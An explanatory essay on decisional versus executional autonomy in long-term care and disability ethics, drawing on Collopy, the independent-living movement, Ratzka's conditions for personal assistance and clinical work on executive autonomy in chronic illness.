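# Decisional versus executional autonomy in assistance relationships

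## What the distinction separates

A woman who can no longer wash herself can still decide whether a helper washes her in the morning or the evening, whether to use the shower or the basin, and whether to leave her hair until Friday. Writers on the ethics of long-term care, the help that old or disabled people receive over months and years at home or in an institution, distinguish *decisional autonomy* from *executional autonomy*. Decisional autonomy is having and using the authority to decide about one's own affairs, and executional autonomy is being able to carry out one's decisions oneself. The woman has lost her executional autonomy over washing, but her decisional autonomy appears intact.

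People disagree about whether decisional autonomy stays intact when someone else carries out a person's decisions. Disabled people's organisations hold the independent-living position, which defines independence as control over one's life, whoever performs the tasks. On this view, a helper who follows instructions does not reduce a person's independence. Critics reply variously that doing things is part of running one's life, that helpers cannot avoid making decisions of their own, or that control is weaker than it looks when it depends on a helper's cooperation. The same question arises for AI agents, which send messages, make purchases and take other actions on a user's instructions.

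Real cases are less tidy than the woman at the basin, because people lose executional autonomy one part at a time. *Living with Uncertainty* (Breitholtz, Snellman and Fagerberg, 2013) reports interviews with seven Swedes between 80 and 91 who lived alone with daily visits from municipal carers. One said of the carers who help with the morning shower, "They do exactly what I tell them." The carers stand by at the step into the cubicle, make the bed while the bather washes, and come back when called to wash the bather's back. The bather does most of the washing, delegates one awkward part, and decides about all of it.

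### An ethics made for hospitals

The ethicist Bart Collopy drew the distinction in a 1988 paper in *The Gerontologist*. He defined decisional autonomy as the ability and freedom to make decisions without coercion or restraint, and autonomy of execution as the ability and freedom to act on them. Read literally, that wording would let a person "act on" a decision by sending someone else. Executional autonomy has to mean doing the thing oneself if it is to distinguish a person's own actions from a helper's. It also differs from *executive autonomy*, a term from the ethics of chronic illness for the mental and physical capacity to plan, sequence and carry out what one has decided.

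Before Collopy's paper, MacMillan (1986), in *Autonomy Shown in Life Histories of Elderly People and a Nursing Response*, split autonomy into thought, will and action, and used the split to analyse the life histories of 13 people over 70 who had recently been in hospital. Collopy's paper appeared in a supplement connected with a programme on autonomy in long-term care funded by the Retirement Research Foundation, an American charity. Hofland (1988) introduced the supplement and the programme in *Autonomy in long term care*.

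The programme had an ethics of hospital treatment to work with. A surgeon explains an operation and its risks, the patient agrees or refuses, and if the patient agrees the surgeon operates. Patients never carry out their own operations, and nobody thinks them less autonomous for it. They are expected only to decide, so the ethical attention goes to the moment of consent. *Autonomy and dignity in frail elders*, a post on the geriatrics and palliative care blog GeriPal, reports that *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, spends 41 pages on respect for autonomy, 34 of them on informed consent.

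Consent forms do not cover most of what matters in a nursing home, such as being able to make a private phone call or have a space of one's own. Care there also has no single moment of authorisation. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* gives the example of treating agitation and similar symptoms in people with dementia: staff assess, try something, watch how the resident responds and adjust, and each conversation along the way is a chance to ask what the resident prefers or to reverse an earlier choice. The hospital model also overlooks that long-term care takes over acts adults ordinarily perform for themselves, such as getting up, dressing and eating. When someone else performs these acts, the question of who decides about them comes up several times a day, and a signature on the day of admission does not settle it.

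Collopy thought that many quarrels in long-term care began with people using "autonomy" for different things, and set out six pairs of opposites, with case studies for each:

- decisional versus executional: making a choice, or carrying it out;
- direct versus delegated: deciding and acting for oneself, or authorising someone else to decide;
- competent versus incapacitated: the choices of someone able to judge, or of someone whose judgement has failed or is in doubt;
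- authentic versus inauthentic: choices that fit a person's character and values, or that do not;
- immediate versus long-range: freedom today, or freedom over the months to come, which today's choice may use up;
- negative versus positive: a claim that others keep out, or a claim on their support.

Later authors sometimes shorten the list. In *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*, van Loon, Janssen and colleagues (2023) credit Collopy with five dimensions: delegated, decisional, executional, direct and authentic autonomy. They list single poles instead of pairs and omit competence. The omission matters because much of the trouble in practice comes from confusing a person who cannot act with one who cannot judge.

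### Handing over a task and handing over a choice

The distinction between decisional and executional autonomy is most easily confused with the one between direct and delegated autonomy. Suppose a man tells his helper either "put the blue shirt on me" or "choose a shirt for me". In the first case, he has made the decision and the helper executes it. In the second, he has delegated the decision, or at least the choice of shirt, to the helper.

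The distinction between decisional and executional autonomy does not depend on physical ability. A man who can use his arms can ask his wife to choose a shirt and then put it on himself, so that she decides and he executes. A man who cannot lift his arms can specify the shirt, the order of the sleeves and how many buttons to leave undone, while someone else dresses him. People delegate for their own reasons, such as trust, tiredness or lack of interest. Moilanen, Suhonen and Kangasniemi (2024), in *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care*, treat delegation as one of the ways older people exercise autonomy, so long as they authorise the other person freely.

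Both kinds of handover can occur within a minute of each other. Another person interviewed by Breitholtz and colleagues delegated the storing of linen to a favourite carer, who put it away wherever she thought best and "can do whatever she wants here". When the client wanted a particular pair of trousers, the same carer knew which closet to look in and fetched them, carrying out a choice the client had made.

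A person delegates a decision only if they could have kept it. Research on residents' preferences has tended to blur the difference between delegating a decision and never being asked. In *Autonomy, in Context*, a study of 100 mentally able residents in six care facilities in Victoria, British Columbia, Funk (2002) observes that researchers usually place people on a scale from passive to active, with shared decisions in the middle. This scale puts a resident who says "let my son decide" at the passive end, beside a resident whom nobody asked. In an earlier study that Funk reports, 38 per cent of residents did not want to take part in decisions about whether staff should try to resuscitate them. Pressing them to decide would hardly respect their autonomy. But Funk also notes that people who have spent years in a system that never consulted them may say they prefer not to be involved, and staff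 who take them at their word will go on not consulting them.

It can be hard for an observer to tell whether a person has authorised someone else to decide for them or the other person has simply taken over. Van Loon and colleagues followed 17 residents of two Dutch nursing-home units through parts of a day, to see how people who could make decisions but often could not carry them out kept control of their lives. One woman had aphasia, a loss of speech or language after brain damage, and her husband spent most of the day with her. The researchers recorded that she transferred autonomy to him. They may well have been right, but they did not interview her, and a husband answering for his wife looks much the same in either case.

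### Who needs hands and who needs a judge

Unlike delegation, which is a choice, being unable to decide or to carry out a decision is a condition. A person may have either inability, both, or neither, and taking a daily tablet can illustrate all four cases.

| | Can carry it out | Cannot carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Can decide** | A woman reads about a blood-pressure drug, agrees to it and takes it every morning. | A woman agrees to the drug, but arthritis stops her opening the packet, so an aide does it. |
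| **Cannot decide** | A man with dementia swallows tablets easily but cannot follow what they are for, or recall that he took one an hour ago. | A man with late dementia can neither understand the prescription nor hold a cup. His daughter agrees to it and a nurse gives him the drug. |

The woman with arthritis needs physical help, while the men with dementia need someone to judge on their behalf, whatever their physical abilities. The kind of help a person needs may also differ between taking tablets and making bank transfers, and may change from a good day to a bad one. When patients cannot decide, clinicians have a settled procedure, which is to find a surrogate. They are less sure what to do for the woman who can decide but cannot act, and Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, counts such patients among the greatest challenges that health care providers face. Clinicians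 may be tempted to find her a surrogate when she asked for physical help.

Maitland, a health care ethicist, describes the case of Mrs White, an 83-year-old widow who lives alone in a one-bedroom flat. A year ago she fell on the pavement and broke her hip. Since coming home she has had an aide for 15 hours a week and a monthly visit from a nurse. The flat is full of old furniture, newspapers and her late husband's books. Her two cats' dishes lie about the floor, and in summer she gets by with one fan. The neighbourhood has become less safe. The aide would like her to throw out the "junk", and suspects that a nephew who visits occasionally is taking money from Mrs White. The nurse suggests more hours of help, then raises the possibility of assisted living. Mrs White turns down both. She likes her privacy and intends to stay in the flat for the rest of her life.

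Mrs White is physically frail, but Maitland presents her as mentally able. Collopy warned that people who deal with old clients read "physical frailty as cognitive frailty", take odd habits for mental disorder, and treat an occasional lapse as proof of permanent incapacity. Maitland quotes the warning, and every part of it applies to Mrs White, who has a mended hip, a flat full of newspapers, and one bad fall behind her. These facts are relevant to how dangerous her life is, but not to whether she understands the danger. The nephew is a harder matter, because if he is taking money it would help to know whether she is aware of it, but the way to find out is to ask her. According to Maitland, doubts about an old patient's capacity arise most often when the patient disagrees with what the professionals recommend, and probably no one would have questioned Mrs White's capacity if she had agreed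 to assisted living.

Hospitals can make the same mistake without anyone declaring the patient incompetent. In Maitland's account, staff consult a patient carefully about each treatment during her stay. At discharge, however, a physician who may never have seen her out of bed says it is unsafe for her to go home, therapists with heavy caseloads sometimes agree based on her chart, and her family hears that it has two days to choose a facility. The staff have judged only that she cannot manage at home, but she also loses the decision about where to live. Maitland gives no figures for how often this happens. MacMillan cites older evidence of the pattern on hospital wards, a 1979 report that only patients who could dress themselves had any control over when they got up or went to bed. The other patients were denied that choice even though choosing a time does not require being able to dress.

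None of this makes Mrs White's flat safe, and Collopy accepted that risk matters. According to Maitland, Collopy argued that physical safety is one value among several, and that staff should estimate harm from "solid predictors" rather than the worst case they can imagine, and take into account the old person's own willingness to bear the risk. Collopy also wanted safety to include psychological safety, which for Mrs White might depend largely on having two cats and a window.

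Being able to decide also does not entitle a person to other people's labour. Maitland takes an example from the philosopher John Arras, in which a patient insists on going home and assumes that her daughter, a single mother with a full-time job, will come whenever she is needed. That patient is making plans for her daughter's life as well as her own. Families often bargain over such things. Mrs Moran, another widow in Maitland's essay, is 88, has congestive heart failure and lives up a flight of stairs. She refused her son's offer of a flat in a building with a lift. After a family meeting she went home on two conditions, that she wear an alarm button and that she not go downstairs unless one of her six children was there. Maitland presents this as a good outcome, and it may have been. But her children were worried about execution, whether she could get back up the stairs, and she addressed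 that worry by giving up a decision, when to go down for the post.

### Four meanings of one word

Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy" itself. Lars Sandman, a Swedish ethicist whose analysis Breitholtz and colleagues adopt, separates four things that people value under that name: self-determination, freedom, desire fulfilment and independence. Self-determination, which Breitholtz and colleagues regard as the most central, is deciding in accordance with one's own will. Independence concerns carrying decisions out, regardless of who made them. Freedom means roughly having options open, and desire fulfilment means roughly getting what one wants.

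The Swedish interviews show that self-determination, independence, freedom and the fulfilment of desires can occur separately, so a care service could score well on any one of them and badly on the rest. The bather who told the carers when to come and wash the back had self-determination and, except for the back, independence. Another participant longed for an omelette, but the municipality's rules allowed carers to heat food in a microwave and forbade them to use a frying pan. This person could decide to have an omelette but lacked the freedom to get one, because the option did not exist. The client whose favourite carer put away the linen unasked had a desire fulfilled without deciding anything.

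In care work, "autonomy" often means only independence. Carneiro and Ayres (2021), in *Older adult health and primary care*, interviewed 16 professionals and 8 older patients at a public clinic in São Paulo. A nurse there described autonomy as an old person going to the market, paying bills and showering alone, "without depending on someone". A geriatrician at the same clinic said that a person who depends physically on someone else still has full autonomy, because autonomy is the ability to decide what happens in one's life. Some patients shared the nurse's view. An 84-year-old woman regretted that her son had to stop work to take her places. The interviews show that colleagues who treat the same patients may mean different things by "autonomy", though one clinic can't establish how common each meaning is.

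Researchers in gerontology have mostly moved towards the geriatrician's sense of autonomy. Andresen and Puggaard (2008), in *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, note that a number of them propose looking at whether people make autonomous decisions, irrespective of frailty or restrictions on action. Andresen and Puggaard's own trial, in nine Danish nursing homes, depended on this definition. It tested whether a programme built on each resident's own wishes would raise their sense of autonomy, and every participant needed help with at least one basic activity such as eating, dressing or using the toilet. If the questionnaire had equated autonomy with managing unaided, all of them would have scored lower before the programme began.

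One version of the narrow usage ties independence to a place. Collopy observed that for many old people, independence comes to mean staying out of a nursing home, even if that leaves them "struggling on in the community with lean possibilities and limited options" (quoted in Maitland). Mrs White may be one of them. But if she moved, she would mostly lose small decisions, about when to eat and get up, what to keep and whether to have cats, and a nursing home could in principle leave many of these to her. The São Paulo nurse would have to say that Mrs White loses some autonomy with every task the aide takes over, while the geriatrician would ask who decides about the newspapers.

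## The claim that an assistant's help leaves the decision intact

The São Paulo geriatrician's view, that people who depend on others physically can still have full autonomy, is also the founding idea of the independent living movement. In Disabled In Action's *A conversation with Judy Heumann on Independent Living*, Heumann, an American disability activist, begins her account with Ed Roberts, a student who used a respirator after polio. He lived in the campus medical unit at the University of California at Berkeley because the university had never housed anyone with so severe a disability. Disabled students there started a programme that repaired wheelchairs and helped people find housing and personal assistants. Disabled people in the town wanted the same help, and a centre opened in the early 1970s to provide it.

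Simon Brisenden, a pioneer of the movement in Britain, wrote in 1989 that having "control over their lives" makes people independent, and that they need not "perform every task themselves". Heumann likewise takes independent living to mean directing other people to do what she could do herself if she had no disability. She says the idea was never that people should do things alone, and she half regrets the name because in many cultures "independent" suggests being on one's own.

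The independent living movement was arguing with rehabilitation medicine, which used "independence" to mean something else. According to DeJong and Shreve's *IL and Traditional Paradigms* (1978), rehabilitation professionals locate the problem in the individual and aim for maximum self-care, while the movement locates it in the environment, and partly in rehabilitation itself, and aims for control over acceptable options for everyday life. A man who takes two hours to dress unaided is a success by the rehabilitation standard. By the movement's standard, he might do better to have someone dress him in fifteen minutes if he has other plans for the morning. Both meanings are still in use. *Independence*, Think Local Act Personal's guide to the word in English social care, warns that "keeping people independent" is sometimes taken to mean that people should do everything for themselves.

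Adolf Ratzka, a research economist who has needed help with getting up, washing and dressing since his youth, makes the fullest case for the movement's meaning. From 17 to 22 he lived in a German institution, where he had to go to bed at eight because that was the only time enough staff were on duty. In the 1970s he used Stockholm's municipal home help. In *User control over services as a precondition for self-determination* (2002), he recalls that two workers went from client to client every night in a fixed order, starting with older people at five in the afternoon. They were rarely on time, and if he went out for the evening he might not get to bed that night. Later he received cash from the state and recruited, trained and scheduled his own staff. "I am the boss," he writes. He says the change made it possible for him to pursue a career, marry and have a child.

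Ratzka is an advocate, and his life is a single case. But it makes a useful comparison because he needed other people's physical help in both Germany and Stockholm, before and after the cash payments. The difference was who decided when the helpers came and what they did.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Autonomy is authority over one's own affairs: having and using the power to settle what happens in them.
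2. A person can settle what happens without performing the task that brings it about.
3. Nobody performs every such task. An employer leaves the typing to a secretary and a client leaves the bricklaying to a builder, and neither has less authority over the letter or the house as a result.
4. So needing another person's hands does not in itself reduce a person's authority.

The first premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. If autonomy is the authority to decide, then losing executional autonomy cannot reduce it, whatever other harm the loss may do. Collopy counted both decisional and executional autonomy as kinds of autonomy, and the premise gives those who agree no reason to change their minds. Ratzka's history supports the argument in part, by showing that authority can vary enormously while the need for help stays the same, and that he cared a great deal about the variation. But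 it can't show that needing help involves no loss, since he never stopped needing it.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the UN disability convention, words this more carefully. In *General comment No. 5* (2017), its interpretation of the right to live independently and be included in the community (Article 19), the committee writes that independent living should not be interpreted "solely" as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself, and that it should be regarded as the freedom to choose and control. The word "solely" implies that the ability may still matter.

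Premise 2 holds for most of what assistants do. Someone who wants to be clean, dressed and at work by nine gets what they decided on, no matter who washes and dresses them. The premise fails when the decision is to do something oneself. An assistant can drive a swimmer to the pool and help her into the water, but can't swim her ten lengths for her. Ratzka's list of what he needs assistants for includes bathing, gardening, fixing the house and hanging out with friends, and for the last, assistants can only get him there. The premise also assumes that the instruction determines the result, but every instruction leaves some choices to the person who follows it.

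The builder and secretary examples in premise 3 give the argument much of its appeal, and they establish that people can use others' labour and still be in charge. But a person who needs help to reach the toilet can't wait until the afternoon, whereas a client with a bad builder can stay in the old house for another year. Most assistance users also spend public money, in amounts that officials set, while the client spends their own. In one respect, though, an assistance user can be better placed than the client. Ratzka trains his assistants and knows the job better than they do, while the client has to take the builder's word about which walls are holding up the roof.

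These differences all concern the terms on which a person gets help. The terms matter because physical help alone neither secures a person's control over decisions nor takes it away. Ratzka had plenty of help in the institution but little control. This is why the conclusion needs the words "in itself", and why the movement has put so much effort into contracts, budgets and rotas.

### Full authority, or as much as anyone else's

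The four steps show that directing an assistant does not reduce a person's authority. They do not establish the stronger claim, often made by the movement's supporters, that the person keeps *full* authority, because someone whose control was incomplete before they needed help still has incomplete control afterwards. Elizabeth Semkiw, a disabled person whose account of independent living appears on the website of the Independent Living Institute, the Swedish organisation that Ratzka directed, says that she controls her finances, activities, schedule and routine, as most people do, and adds that "nobody can have perfect control".

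Most of the movement's formal statements explicitly compare disabled people with other people. Ratzka (2017), in *Self-determination for Persons with Extensive Disabilities through Direct Payments for Personal Assistance*, demands the same choices and control that non-disabled siblings, neighbours and friends take for granted. The UN committee asks for the same degree of choice and control as other members of the community, but it also states that assistance schemes in which the disabled person lacks "full self-determination and self-control" do not comply with Article 19.

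The two standards are easier to reconcile than they look. Nobody else has a say in how a woman's neighbour washes her hair or when the neighbour goes to bed. If the woman is to have as much authority as the neighbour, nobody else should have a say in how her assistant washes her hair, which gives her very nearly full authority over it. Assistants do much of their work in matters of this kind. Rents and employers limit where the neighbour can live and what job she can do, so in those matters the argument supports only authority "no less than other people's" for the woman, and nobody could reasonably want more from it.

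### Who hires, trains, schedules and pays

Ratzka does not think that authority survives just any kind of help. In his 2017 article he sets five conditions for personal assistance, and holds that users have very little influence over their lives without them:

- Users employ their assistants, or buy the service from competing providers.
- They control who works, when, where, how and on which tasks.
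- Each user is the boss, free to design an individual arrangement.
- The state pays the money to the user, and pays enough to cover the necessary hours at competitive wages, with administration.
- The amount depends on need alone, whatever the user's income, household, housing, diagnosis, address or age.

*Model National Personal Assistance Policy*, which Ratzka (2004) edited for disabled people's organisations in eight European countries, sets out the boss's powers to hire, train, schedule, supervise and, if necessary, fire assistants.

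Each of these powers protects against a particular way of losing control. In the institution, Ratzka had to accept the most intimate help from people he did not get along with. People who choose their assistants can usually avoid this. Training matters because whoever trains an assistant decides what counts as doing the job properly. Swedish schools run courses for assistants that last from several weeks to more than a year and cover medical diagnoses and the law. According to Ratzka, many users dislike these courses because they suggest that users cannot instruct assistants themselves. These users would prefer the government to subsidise training users to supervise.

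Formal employment seems to matter less than these practical powers. Jill Weiss, whose account the Independent Living Institute also publishes, picks her own workers, although an agency legally employs them. "They and I know that they are my employees," she says. But Weiss also uses her own money to pay for extra hours and for things the government's guidelines exclude, which many people could not afford to do.

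A person can control an assistance budget without deciding its size. In Sweden, officials assess how many hours a week each person needs, and the person can appeal in court. Ratzka reports, from a 2011 social insurance survey, that 16 per cent of recipients had jobs and another 24 per cent could have worked with more hours of assistance. This second group may well have had complete authority over their assistants, but they had less say than their neighbours over whether to take a job. Swedish law, as Ratzka described it in 2017, also fails to meet his condition about age. People who became disabled after 65 could not get the payments, so Mrs White, who broke her hip in her eighties, would have had to make do with municipal help or a residential home.

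The UN committee built most of Ratzka's conditions into its definition of personal assistance as support that the disabled person directs. The person controls the money, contracts or employs the assistants, recruits, trains and supervises them, and decides who delivers the service and how, when and where. Assistants work one to one, and users share them only if they fully and freely consent. Parts of the definition follow the wording of the 2004 model policy so closely that the committee probably drew on it, directly or through later texts. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that the independent-living position is correct. But a government that offers something else under the name of personal assistance will have to answer to the committee for it.

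Ratzka and the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities both let users choose how much of the management to take on, and the committee's *Guidelines on deinstitutionalization, including in emergencies* (2022) repeat the point. In 2002 about 70 per cent of Swedish recipients bought their assistance from local governments, and some 15 per cent had formed cooperatives. Ratzka left the paperwork to his own cooperative. A user who lets a provider draw up the rota has delegated that decision and can take it back or take the money elsewhere, whereas a home-care client whose agency draws up the rota never had that decision to delegate.

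### One morning under two arrangements

The difference between personal assistance and home care shows most clearly in small things. In *Comparison between personal assistance and home care work*, Mladenov, Elder-Woodward and colleagues (2022) use a table to compare who decides each aspect of the two services, from recruitment to accountability. Suppose a man cannot get out of bed, wash or dress without help. On Tuesday he has a meeting at nine, and his daughter has to be at school before that. Someone lifts, washes and dresses him under either service, but the services differ in who makes the decisions about that help.

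| Point to settle | Home care | Personal assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes | The agency, which may send someone else on Wednesday | The man, who recruited the assistant |
| When he gets up | The agency, through its fixed hours and its round of clients | The man, who draws up the schedule |
| Shower or basin | The agency has the last word, though it may consider his preference | The man |
| The right way to lift and wash him | The agency and its trainers | The man, who trained the assistant |
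| Which shirt he wears | Usually the man | The man |
| Whether the helper packs his daughter's lunch | The agency or local authority, through its list of tasks | The man |
| Whether the helper comes to the meeting | The agency or local authority, which mostly limits help to the home | The man |
| Who comes if the helper is ill | The agency | The man |
| What happens if the work is poor | The agency, if he complains | The man, who can retrain or dismiss the assistant |
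| How many hours of help he gets | The local authority | The public body that funds him |

The row about the shirt departs from Mladenov and colleagues' comparison, in which the agency decides what home care is given, when, how and by whom. In practice, a home-care worker will often ask the client. The Swedish bather whose municipal carers did "exactly what I tell them" had a good deal of control over how the shower went, possibly as much as many people with personal assistants have. But that control depended on the carers' goodwill and on the municipality's rules, the same kind of rules that kept another client from getting an omelette. A home-care worker answers to the agency, so an instruction from the client is in effect a request. If the meeting moves to eight, the man with personal assistance can change the assistant's hours, while the man with home care can only ring the office and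 ask for a different time.

The last row is nearly the same in both columns. Neither man decides how much help he gets, though the one with personal assistance can use four hours one day and eight the next.

The arrangement in the right-hand column also involves a lot of work. If the assistant calls in sick at six in the morning, the man has to find a replacement, since only he may send one. As an employer, he is responsible for tax and insurance, although a support group can run the payroll. Some people would gladly give up control over several items in the table to have less of this work, and on Ratzka's terms they may, as long as the choice is theirs.

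Mladenov and colleagues, some of whom belong to independent-living organisations, compare personal assistance as the movement wants it with home care as agencies usually provide it. They acknowledge that real arrangements may differ and that each service sometimes takes on features of the other. A table of personal assistance as people actually get it would need some qualifications. In the first row, for example, the man can choose his assistant only from those who apply. Morris (2023), who counts herself among the disabled people who campaigned successfully for direct payments in Britain, now concludes that "it is about the money". If the payments cannot compete with supermarket wages, Morris argues, a normal life is out of reach. In that case the man has all the powers in the right-hand column but no assistant to direct.

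### Doing things oneself, and needing help to decide

The argument is compatible with valuing doing things oneself. Ratzka tells of a man in Stockholm whose 30-kilometre trips to work by special transport cost the local government 60,000 euros a year. The man preferred to drive his own adapted car but could not afford the petrol, so he offered to take 6,000 euros in cash instead. The rules did not allow it. Ratzka sides with the man, whose proposal would have given him more executional autonomy and saved the public a good deal of money. The independent-living position lets each person decide which tasks are worth doing themselves, so someone might choose to drive but have an assistant button their shirt.

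The position also does not imply that everyone can direct an assistant unaided. The four steps apply to people like the woman with arthritis, who agreed to take her tablets but could not open the packet. They do not apply to the man with dementia who could swallow the tablets but could not understand what they were for, because he has difficulty with the decision itself.

The movement still wants to include people like him. Under the model policy that Ratzka edited, officials may not refuse someone payments for being unable to manage assistants, and the payments cover the cost of people who help with managing them. The UN committee extends the right to people who communicate through facial expressions, body position or sounds. It holds that a person can control assistance through supported decision-making, in which others help the person reach and express a decision that remains their own.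 In its 2022 guidelines, the committee adds that everyone should have access to personal assistance, however much support they need to exercise their legal capacity.

This extension is generous, but it needs its own argument. A friend who talks a user through two candidates for a job leaves the choice with the user. But the model policy also allows a legal representative to step in when a user cannot select or evaluate services even with support, and a representative who then picks the provider has made the choice. The committee itself lists substitute decision-making about where people live among the barriers to independent living. A representative who knows the man well may still make a better choice for him than an agency would by rota, but the examples of the builder and the secretary don't show that the choice is his.

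## The view that carrying out is part of autonomy

Ratzka knows what he wants done and can organise other people to do it. Doctors who treat long-term illness often meet patients who know what they want done but can't get it done, even though they are physically able to do it. For example, a woman with diabetes and heart disease agrees to a plan at the clinic, understands it and means to follow it, but three months later she has followed hardly any of it.

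In a 2009 article in *The American Journal of Bioethics*, Aanand Naik, Carmel Dyer, Mark Kunik and Laurence McCullough argued that medical ethics described chronically ill patients badly. In their view, doctors had come to equate respecting autonomy with respecting decisions, and paid almost no attention to whether patients could carry their decisions out. Naik and his colleagues proposed that autonomy has two components, decisional autonomy and executive autonomy. Executive autonomy is the capacity to plan, sequence and perform the tasks that a treatment requires. Because a patient may have either component without the other, they wanted doctors to assess both when evaluating a chronically ill patient's capacity.

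Naik and his co-authors wrote about chronic illness because it leaves much of the work of treatment to the patient. As Arrieta Valero (2019) explains in *Autonomies in Interaction*, a chronically ill patient authorises a plan, as in hospital, but then has to carry out much of it at home, for years. In developed countries, patients on long-term treatment follow it about half the time on average. According to Arrieta Valero, clinicians tend to attribute this to refusal or poor understanding. Naik and his co-authors add that the patient may have understood the plan and wanted to follow it, but been unable to.

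If carrying out decisions is part of autonomy, the independent-living argument fails because its first premise equates autonomy with authority over one's affairs. Someone who cannot carry out a decision themselves would have lost some autonomy, no matter how good their help is.

### Explaining a drug schedule and following it

Doctors usually judge capacity by four criteria, which Noe, Gaba and Munjal (2024) set out in *Stated Versus Demonstrated Decision-Making Capacity*: the patient communicates a consistent choice, understands the relevant information, appreciates their own situation and reasons about the options. A patient can satisfy all four by talking, and Noe and colleagues add that critics find the criteria too "cognitive".

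Suppose a man of 76 has heart failure, diabetes and thinning bones. He takes a water tablet every morning, and a second one if he has gained two kilos in three days. He takes diabetes tablets with breakfast and supper. On Sundays he takes a bone tablet on an empty stomach and stays upright for half an hour before eating. In the consulting room he explains all this without a mistake, including why his weight matters, and says he wants to stay out of hospital. He plainly has the capacity to consent. But at home he leaves the scales under the bed and hasn't taken most of his Sunday tablets.

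Naik, Lai and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing capacity in suspected cases of self-neglect*, recommend "articulate, then demonstrate" to find out whether someone can both make and implement a decision. The man has articulated his plan. To have him demonstrate it, the doctor might ask him to fill an empty weekly pill box from his packets, or tell him what he weighed on each of the last four mornings and ask what he would take today. A nurse could also count the tablets at his flat. *Development of a Conceptual Framework for Severe Self-Neglect* cites a study that counted the tablets of old people who neglected themselves. They said they took their medication as prescribed, but the number of tablets left in the bottles did not match what they said.

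When a man fails only the demonstration, Naik and his co-authors recommend diagnosis and support. He has still chosen the treatment, and the pill box gives no reason for anyone else to choose it for him. The doctor has learned that another prescription will not help much.

A failed demonstration or a pill count does not show why the tablets are still there. The man may be unable to open the packet or put the steps in order, or he may have forgotten. He may also have decided against the water tablet because on the mornings he takes it he can't go further than the nearest toilet. Arrieta Valero's main example, psoriasis, has the same problem. This chronic skin disease seldom limits what people can do, yet an estimated 85 per cent of Spanish patients with mild to moderate psoriasis do not follow their treatment properly, and Arrieta Valero suggests that assessing their executive capacity might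 help. But nearly half of psoriasis patients never buy the prescribed product, many find creams and ointments one of the worst aspects of the disease, and the results often disappoint. Many of the 85 per cent may have decided that the cream is not worth the trouble. Arrieta Valero did not measure anyone's executive capacity, so the example cannot show how many patients were unable to follow the treatment.

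Research on self-neglect provides better evidence. *Development of a Conceptual Framework for Severe Self-Neglect* reports a study in which decline in executive function (the mental work of planning, starting and monitoring actions) was associated with a higher risk of self-neglect, while overall cognitive ability and memory for events showed no independent association. The finding is only correlational and concerns people in serious trouble, but it supports the view that planning can fail on its own and that the failure matters.

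### Missing hands and missing plans

Naik and his co-authors list functional, educational and cognitive barriers to a patient's executing a plan, without separating them. This puts a woman whose arthritis keeps her from opening a packet of tablets in the same class as a man who opens the packet but never gets round to taking one. Arrieta Valero distinguishes the two cases. He uses "functional autonomy" for the material possibility of doing a task, such as dressing without help, and "executive autonomy" for holding to a course of action, such as giving up smoking.

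*Clinical and Ethical Implications of Impaired Executive Control Functions for Patient Autonomy* (Workman, McCullough and colleagues, 2000) describes a severe failure of planning in a case from Houston. Mr A, a 74-year-old, lived alone in squalor, with cartons of rusting cans stacked several feet high in his driveway. He did not take his medicines, and he believed that his son and neighbours were trying to steal from him. He scored 28 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and orientation, and a psychiatrist who saw him during an earlier admission did not find him incapacitated. A scan showed damage to a frontal lobe, consistent with a stroke. Medication cleared up the delusions, but afterwards he sat in the day area and "would never begin any activity on his own", though he joined in appropriately once somebody else got him started.

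The team recommended a nursing home for Mr A. He strongly disagreed but offered no other plan, and in the end he went. Workman and colleagues defend the outcome. They argue that a patient's right to refuse presupposes that the patient can make and carry out an alternative plan, and that since Mr A could not, someone else had to decide for him.

That argument moves rather quickly from needing help with a plan to losing the decision. What the staff saw in the day area could equally show that he needed someone to come in every morning and get things going. The case report mentions no attempt to try this at his home, although Workman and colleagues favoured a trial period at home with regular visits for another patient, Mr B. Mr A's delusions and the state of his house may have ruled it out. His going quietly is poor evidence that he had changed his mind about the nursing home. Workman and colleagues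 warn that some patients with this kind of damage follow whatever cue is in front of them, so a clinician can produce an "acceptance" the patient never really gave.

The 2000 paper also classifies the problem differently from the 2009 paper, though McCullough and Kunik worked on both. It places planning inside decisional autonomy, on the ground that an intentional choice is one "willed in accordance with a plan", while the 2009 paper puts planning in a separate component. Mr A's inability to plan therefore counts against his refusal under the earlier scheme, but under the later one a doctor can accept the refusal and look for help with the plan.

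The independent-living argument fully covers the woman with arthritis, who needs only an aide's hands. Mr A is a harder case because directing an assistant is itself executive work. Recruiting assistants, drawing up a rota and finding a replacement at short notice all require the ability to plan, start and sequence tasks. Ratzka is evidently very good at these things, so we can infer little from his success about people who struggle to do them at all.

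Some planning failures fall within the argument, depending on what the helper has to supply. The man of 76 can illustrate each case.

| Why the tablets are still in the packet | What would help | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| His fingers cannot open it | Someone to open it when he asks | The man |
| He never gets started | A prompt at eight, which he has asked for | The man, in advance |
| He loses track when the day goes wrong | Someone who works out what to take now, and when | The man about the treatment, the helper about part of the plan |
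| He has gone off the water tablet | A talk with his doctor | The man, who has changed his mind |

A man who tells his assistant on Monday to get him started every morning has kept the decision, and is using the assistant much as other people use an alarm clock. In the third row, the assistant decides something that the man has not decided and perhaps could not. He can authorise this, which makes it a legitimate delegated decision. Even then, he does not make every decision that morning, and the assistant does more than carry his decisions out.

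To ask for a prompt, a person must also know that he needs one. *Knowing Your Own Strength*, a philosophical paper that draws on cases of frontal brain injury, argues that people are less autonomous to the extent that they cannot assess their own capacities. Someone who knows that he never gets started can arrange to be prompted, but someone who sincerely believes that he takes his tablets will see no reason to let an assistant in. *Who can stay at home?* (2004), which discusses how to judge whether an old person can go on living alone, accordingly gives weight to the combination of unsafe actions, poor executive function and refusal of help. It holds that unsafe actions alone do not restrict a person's choice, so Mrs White's newspapers and cat dishes would not be enough to restrict hers.

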